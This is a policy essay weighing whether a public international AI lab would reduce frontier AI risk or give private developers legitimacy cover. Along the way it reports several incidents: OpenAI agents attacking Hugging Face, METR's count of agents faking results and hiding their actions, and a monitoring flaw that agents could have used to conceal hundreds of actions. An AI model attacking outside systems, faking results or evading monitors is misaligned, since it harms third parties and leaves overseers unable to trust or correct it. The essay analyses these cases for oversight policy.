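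Some safety methods could increase risk by making models more capable. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, warn about research that gets the same ability from a smaller "black box", meaning a model whose inner workings nobody understands. The aim is to make a model easier to control, but a company could apply the technique to its largest model and get a much more capable one. They recommend vetting such research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states. A public lab that did this would also slow the spread of useful methods.

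Preventing some of the 2026 failures did not require new methods. Cutting a training system off from the internet is an old precaution, but OpenAI applied it fully only after the September incident. Other failures are harder to prevent. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings about the July attack, OpenAI considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better isolation can stop an agent from reaching Hugging Face, but it does not address why the agent tried to. A public lab could contribute more to alignment, because nobody has a reliable solution that companies could be told to use.

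### Independent tests

A test lowers the risk only if the tester finds the fault and the company then fixes it. If testers find 60 per cent of the dangerous faults and the company properly fixes 80 per cent of those, they remove 48 per cent of the risk from such faults, close to the halving in the first example. If the company fixes only a quarter of what testers find, the same tests remove 15 per cent.

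METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or hiding what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review the investigation of the most serious cases. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data to find out which part of the training led to the behaviour.

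The investigation of the July attack fell short of this. OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. The security company CrowdStrike, which OpenAI (2026) lists among its advisers, checked what the agents had done on the affected networks, while METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names three investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7–13 July. OpenAI dates the behaviour that led to the attack to May, so METR and Redwood could explain how the agents had cooperated during the attack but were not asked to examine the weeks in which the behaviour first appeared.

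Checking that flaws have been fixed is another weak point. When METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its production systems, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October.

A public lab could send people back to check repairs, but extra staff would not be enough. METR could have examined May too if OpenAI had asked it to. The lab would need the right to choose the period it investigates, and a regulator that could act if a company left a serious fault in place. Without these, the lab would still be useful, but it would depend on invitations from companies, as METR does.

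### Evidence for regulators

Companies know much more than regulators about what a safeguard costs and whether it works. A public lab that trained its own models could try the safeguard itself and give regulators a second opinion.

A public lab's most useful product might be a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that something is safe enough to go ahead. Nuclear operators have to write these before they build or run a power station. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that regulators could eventually demand one before each frontier training run and refuse permission if it was not convincing. If a public lab published the safety case for its own training run, including the parts that independent reviewers had rejected, regulators could compare a company's safety case with it. The comparison would be less useful for dangers that the lab's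 weaker model could not pose.

Timing will limit this in the near term. The companies are due to have their minimum standards by the end of January 2027. The federal task force should report at about the same time, since it has 120 days from early October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). EFAI does not start work until the second quarter of 2027. The accord says its measures may later make sense as laws, so lawmakers could be copying the companies' standards before EFAI has trained a model. Existing testers such as AISI are much better placed to offer an alternative in time.

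### A place to continue during a pause

A long international pause would be easier to agree on if some development could continue under joint control. Governments would worry less about losing medical or scientific benefits, and researchers who understood the newest systems could keep working on how to control them. A public lab could be ready to do this work.

The lab could trail the frontier until the pause began, since the companies could then hand over their models. But it would need to be very secure, because a thief could get the best systems in the world by stealing one lab's files. In 2024 no AI company met the third of RAND's five security levels, roughly the level needed to stop criminal syndicates. The lab would also need far more computing power than the 11,400 processors EFAI might have, so governments would have to arrange in advance to borrow or buy the companies' clusters.

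The pauses of 2026 were much too short for any of this to matter. Preparing for a longer one is fairly cheap insurance if the founders limit themselves to a legal agreement and a small secure site, but very expensive if they build a full-size frontier lab.

### Closing the private frontier

Some proposals answer the objection by removing private developers from frontier work. Hausenloy and colleagues propose the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the work people do. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a certain amount of compute. Member states would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, and would stop advanced chips from reaching countries that refused to join.

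The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4 took about twenty times as many, and EUROPA may take forty times as many. The ban would therefore have stopped followers as well as leaders. The limit would have to fall over time as developers learned to do more with less compute.

The consortium's researchers would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and try to make them provably safe. They would move on to stronger models only if they succeeded. A private company could hardly work this way while its rivals kept building stronger models. According to *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, the global limit would let MAGIC do its research without getting caught in a race.

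In the example with three developers, replacing them with one lab that has a 1 per cent risk would reduce the total risk from 3 to 1 per cent. But if inspectors missed one secret developer with a 2 per cent risk, the total would be back at about 3 per cent. A ban on training would also leave companies with the models they had already trained. Hausenloy and colleagues also acknowledge that a single centre might make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different ideas. They suggest a network of fewer than ten labs as a compromise, though it would be harder to secure.

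Brundage would merge the leading projects gradually rather than start with a ban. Companies and countries would first work together on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only then on building more capable systems. During the safety stage, companies would test one another's models, since some of the people best able to find faults in OpenAI's model work for its competitors. To build trust, one company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Each could also make its promise conditional on enough others joining.

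Brundage expects the merged project to get so far ahead that it could slow down whenever safety required it without a reckless outsider catching up. He accepts that this would be possible only while the lead lasted. He also worries that the project could concentrate power dangerously, so he wants many governments and the public to have a say in its decisions. His plan needs the leading companies to join. A trailing public lab that those companies ignored would not give anyone time to slow down.

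Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) combines parts of both plans. Nine founding countries would ban frontier training outside a joint project, then hire one or more companies to do the work. To gain a decisive lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The US would have 52 per cent of the votes, although the most important decisions would also need two-thirds of the founders to agree. The author thinks most of the benefit comes from the monopoly and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship, which would make who employs the engineers much less important than whether anyone else may compete with them.

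All three plans need the US government, and Trump said in September that the country was not going to be "putting on brakes". Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. Forethought's note considers how other countries might persuade the US, including by withholding chipmaking equipment or threatening to build a rival project. A trailing public lab could make the threat of a rival project more believable, but the US would have little reason to fear a lab that was a year behind. The threat also depends on the prospect of a more dangerous race, which would be a strange use for a lab founded on safety.

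### Is a joint lab a distraction?

The LessWrong post that calls a CERN for AI a distraction accepts much of this reasoning. Its author would support a merger of the leading companies combined with a pause, but does not expect that to be on offer, and thinks the realistic alternative is a new lab that trails and changes little. The post therefore asks governments to agree first on red lines, or things no developer may do, and then to create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance.

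Unlike a lab that offers advice, an inspectorate can reach the careless developer. If inspections halved the risk at all three companies in the first example, the total would fall to 1.5 per cent, without anyone having to close a company or build a better model. But red lines also need the support of the countries where the frontier developers are, and a treaty without the US and China would leave out most of those developers. Those two governments seem more likely to accept limits on their companies than to hand the companies' work to a consortium, but neither has accepted binding limits so far.

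The events of 2026 partly support the post's premise that AI safety lacks enforcement more than research, since OpenAI had warnings and did not act on them. They also suggest that research is still needed. An inspector can check whether a company has cut off internet access, but a rule against agents that form harmful plans will be hard to enforce until someone can reliably detect such plans.

The post cites the agreements that protected the ozone layer as an example of governments settling on a goal first and tightening the controls later, but this precedent also helps the case for a lab. Hausenloy and colleagues, citing the same agreements, point out that industry could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with safer ones. Frontier AI has no such replacement yet. If a public lab developed a safer kind of system that was nearly as useful, companies would lose less by giving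 up the dangerous kind, and a treaty would be easier to agree on.

A lab is a distraction only if it takes money or political attention away from better measures. This could happen, because ministers may find it easier to announce a new laboratory than a dispute with Washington. But Finland, Germany and the Netherlands all helped launch EFAI after backing September's Call for Control, which raised the idea of an international institution to verify standards. Those three countries, at least, did not treat the two as alternatives.

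The two institutions could also help each other. A project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a plan by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield in which frontier models would leave a joint lab only under the supervision of an international agency. The lab and the agency could cooperate on a smaller scale even if the companies did not join. Inspectors will need practice at checking training records and chip logs before they can challenge a company's engineers, and companies are unlikely to volunteer for inspections while the inspectors are still making early mistakes. A public lab could let them practise on its own training runs. Those runs would not have to be at the frontier, although inspectors would still need to learn to check much larger clusters.

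## Could a trailing lab give private developers cover?

A public lab that opened its training runs to inspectors could help governments control private developers. Critics of public AI projects fear that a weak lab would instead make the companies look more controlled than they are. Legitimacy cover is the public approval that private developers gain from a public project that does not constrain them. If a public lab gave them enough of this cover, it could be worse than having no lab.

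A trailing lab might give private developers cover in several ways. Ministers could point to it when asked why they have not regulated the companies. It could use up money and experts that regulators need. Companies could gain standing by partnering with it and income by supplying it. And the public could come to believe that governments already run frontier AI development.

For the lab to do net harm, it would have to block more safety than it created. Let *B* be the fall in yearly risk that binding rules would bring, *d* the amount by which the lab lowers the chance of getting those rules, and *r* the fall in risk from the lab's own work. The lab is worse than none if

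*d* × *B* > *r*.

Suppose three developers each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster and binding rules would halve each one's risk, so *B* is 1.5 percentage points. If the lab lowers the chance of such rules from 40 to 30 per cent, the expected loss is 0.15 points. If the lab's methods halved the risk at one developer, the gain would be 0.5 points, which would outweigh the loss. But if no company adopted the lab's methods, it would not reduce the risk, and even a slight delay to legislation would make it harmful.

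### Would governments regulate less?

The best evidence that a modest measure can displace a strict one comes from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials and found that fairly modest voluntary schemes by companies made all three groups less keen on strict regulation.

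In Malhotra (2019), researchers asked people how strongly they supported measures such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then described a voluntary scheme and asked again. In a shallow scheme, companies promised that their containers would be 30 per cent recycled material, and in a deep one 70 per cent. Either half or all of the industry took part. In simulations, the side that wanted regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases without a scheme, 16 per cent when every company joined a shallow scheme, and 4 per cent when every company joined a deep one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they promised.

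If a public AI lab reduced the chance of binding rules in the same proportion as the shallow scheme, from 40 to about 9 per cent, the expected loss in the example above would be about 0.46 points, almost as much as the lab gained by halving the risk at one developer. Any such effect is an inference, because the experiments concerned promises by companies, and a lab promises nothing about how OpenAI will behave. Voters might therefore consider a lab a poor substitute for a law, or they might find it more reassuring than a company's promise because the government would be doing something itself. The White House accord and the companies' planned standards body resemble the schemes in the experiments much more closely than a public lab does.

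By contrast, Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that when companies announced changes such as selling cage-free eggs, public support for a law requiring the same thing could rise, perhaps because people noticed a problem they had ignored. The effect depended on people's politics. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

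Writers on technology ethics have made a similar complaint about AI. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argues that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes companies using the language of ethics to support deregulation. These arguments concern motives and do not measure how many laws failed as a result. The EU published voluntary ethics guidelines for AI in 2019 and still agreed a binding AI Act in 2023. The guidelines did not replace the Act, though they may have delayed it or prepared the way for it.

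The record of public AI bodies is just as hard to interpret. Britain has AISI but no law for it to enforce, which is consistent with the charge, but a British government without AISI might not have legislated either. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI in July 2026, more than four months before seven states launched EFAI. EFAI was already under discussion, but late technical standards and industry pressure are more likely causes of the delay.

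### Money and expert attention

A public lab and a regulator would compete for some of the same people. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 staff, so it would lose about a quarter of them if ten moved to EFAI. No such move has been reported, and EFAI has barely started hiring. The risk comes from the shortage of experts, and the lab would reduce it by training new ones.

There is better evidence of competition for money, though it concerns science budgets. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and AI models. In 2025, members of Congress reintroduced a bill that would make it permanent but specified no funding. CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that if Congress provided no new money, NSF would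 have to take it from the rest of its budget. Other researchers would probably lose funding as a result. A regulator with its own budget would lose nothing directly, but a finance minister who had just paid for a lab might give the regulator less the following year.

### The dispute over the US research resource

The most detailed case that a public AI project can strengthen private companies comes from critics who wrote before NAIRR existed. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes that study the social effects of technology, urged the task force planning NAIRR to recommend against shared infrastructure.

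AI Now and Data & Society argued that recent progress in AI came mainly from computing power and data that a few companies control, so a public resource on the necessary scale would have to license its infrastructure from those companies for years. The companies would receive public money, and researchers would use the companies' tools, which influence the questions they ask. The two groups concluded that a programme meant to "democratize" AI would entrench the companies and make them much harder to regulate. They wanted the money to go to scholarships, research on AI's social effects and democratic control of the technology.

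They also quoted John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford institute that had campaigned for the resource. He thought building a public supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because it would be "obsolete within a few years". So fear of trailing was a reason to depend on the companies. A public lab that insists on the newest hardware may need them more than one that accepts a lag.

NSF launched a pilot in January 2024. In April, Marketplace interviewed Sarah Myers West, AI Now's co-executive director, for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024), and she remained sceptical of the programme's goals. Through the pilot, researchers applied for resources from 13 other federal agencies and 28 partners outside government. The table shows some of the contributions that NSF lists.

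| Contributor | What it offered |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud computing credits, and access to models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers on climate-related projects |
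| Amazon | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| US Department of Energy | Time on its Summit supercomputer |

AI Now and Data & Society were largely right about dependence on the large companies. Nvidia and Microsoft promised $50 million of the roughly $57 million in outside contributions for which NSF gives a dollar value. But the two groups had also said that no adequate resource could be meaningfully separate from those companies, and the pilot did have some public computing, although this meant using older hardware such as Summit, which dated from 2018.

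Their prediction about money fits the pilot less well, because the companies on the list were donating. A donation can still pay off, since cloud credits cost a company less to provide than their face value, and a student who learns Microsoft's tools may later buy them. NSF's figures show neither effect, so the claim that the companies will profit as suppliers remains a forecast.

The companies used the pilot for publicity. NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* called the company's $30 million contribution a key factor in the programme's scale. In *The National Science Foundation Leads the AI Charge with Its NAIRR Pilot*, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said the pilot matched the company's commitment to AI that is "inclusive and beneficial for all". OpenAI offered up to $1.25 million, about 0.25% of the projected cost of 2025's leading training run.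 That is cheap if it improved the company's reputation, but whether it did is unknown.

There is also little sign that the pilot protected its partners from regulation. After it began, California and New York passed laws on frontier AI, and in 2026 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, although both had contributed to the pilot. Congress has passed no comparable federal law, but the president's opposition to AI guardrails is a more likely explanation than a modest research programme.

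The dependence looks set to last. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026), the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators, and NSF will pay $35 million over five years for a centre to run the permanent version. That is $7 million a year, less than half of the $15 million a year that Nvidia pledged for the pilot. The centre will coordinate resources from agencies and companies, so it will still need others to supply most of the computing. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* notes that the programme still has no permanent status in law.

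NAIRR is an imperfect guide to an international lab because it belongs to one country and lends out resources instead of building models. It shows how a public project can come to rely on the companies, but provides little evidence about whether voters or legislators then become more lenient toward them.

### Borrowing CERN's name

People might also misjudge who controls AI because of what governments call their projects. At the Paris summit in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU wanted to repeat CERN's success. The Commission has since described its planned Gigafactories and a bundle of research grants called AI for Science as "akin to a CERN for AI".

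Hoos and Irgens, who lead the researchers' network CAIRNE, accuse the Commission of taking a popular idea and changing its meaning. They point out that CERN is independent of industry and of any single government or institution, including the Commission. Its treaty gives it stable funding for decades, and it brings scientists together in one place before they return home with what they have learned. A series of supercomputers and a few years of grants would provide little of this. CAIRNE has a stake in the name "CERN for AI" because it has campaigned for one since 2018, originally as CLAIRE.

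The Commission has partly conceded the point. In *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*, Swissinfo asked whether Switzerland, which hosts CERN but is outside the EU, could take part. A Commission spokeswoman replied that such initiatives were normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

Hoos and Irgens mainly object that Europe is getting too little for its researchers and its sovereignty. They do not claim that the name "CERN for AI" protects OpenAI. But the name could mislead people about who leads the field. CERN operates the world's most powerful particle accelerator, so people may assume that public scientists lead in AI too. This is a guess about what people believe, and surveys of support for regulation cannot confirm it.

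Those surveys do suggest why companies would value an association with a public lab. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries compared different ways of regulating AI. On average, they preferred government to private authority and international rules to national ones. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, while people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. A company has more to gain from appearing to work under a government in places where people want governments in charge.

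The effect of trust is less clear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted the government were more likely to support both mild and strict AI regulation, while high trust in AI might reduce support. A public lab could therefore help regulators if it raised trust in government, but hurt them if it mainly made people comfortable with AI. However, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

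### What defenders of a lab can reply

Governments can build public AI labs and strengthen AI rules at the same time. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers four months before EFAI launched with the Commission's support. But EFAI has yet to start work, so it is too early to tell from EFAI whether a joint lab weakens rules over time. Critics have no working international AI lab to cite as evidence either.

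A lab can also give regulators expertise they would otherwise have to get from companies. Even NAIRR might help, since OpenAI's credits were partly for research on safety and evaluation. But a supplier that dislikes the results can offer less next time.

Only one of the four mechanisms, that companies gain from being partners, has direct evidence from a public AI project, and that evidence is more about publicity and dependence than profit or political protection. The claim that a lab would replace regulation rests on an analogy with voluntary schemes, for which the evidence is mixed. The claims about lost experts and mistaken voters are plausible inferences. This evidence is enough to justify setting careful terms for a new lab, but not to conclude that having no lab would be safer.

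### How to test a proposal

Anyone can check a proposed lab for the features that would make cover more likely.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who funds and supplies it? | Mostly governments, with several replaceable suppliers and published amounts | One or two companies could shut it down by withdrawing |
| Are binding rules advancing too? | Laws and enforcement budgets keep to their timetable | Ministers cite the lab as a reason to wait |
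| May it publish criticism of its partners? | Partners can remove narrow kinds of secret but cannot veto a report | Partners must approve what it publishes |
| Does it state its lag? | It regularly compares its models with the best closed and open-weight ones | It claims to be at the frontier without a comparison |

The question about binding rules matters most, because a lab cannot displace rules that are already in force. It also needs the most judgement, since laws stall for many reasons. One missed deadline is weak evidence that the lab is displacing rules. Critics would have the evidence they now lack if a minister answered a call for mandatory testing by praising the new lab.

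Funding is easier to check if the figures are public. A draft of the NAIRR bill, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026), would require NSF to seek contributions in kind from industry and other organisations but to report only the categories of sources. Readers could learn that industry had contributed but not, for example, that two companies had supplied most of it. EFAI has disclosed more about its funding, and its disclosures are a partial warning because they show that private partners are supplying most of the resources for its first phase. The partners named so far are not frontier developers, so EFAI would give OpenAI little cover, but EFAI might find it awkward to criticise AMD's chips.

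METR's agreement with Anthropic, which gives the company no veto, is a good model for protecting the right to criticise. A lab that accepts free computing from a company should ask for similar terms, and for a contract long enough that the company cannot withdraw the computing after a critical report.

Public bodies can be frank about trailing the frontier. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most advanced capabilities but needed to stay within "shooting distance" of them. The Commission was less careful when it promised that EUROPA, which may use only about twice GPT-4's training compute, would be at the global forefront. A voter who took that promise literally would be badly mistaken about who controls the strongest AI.
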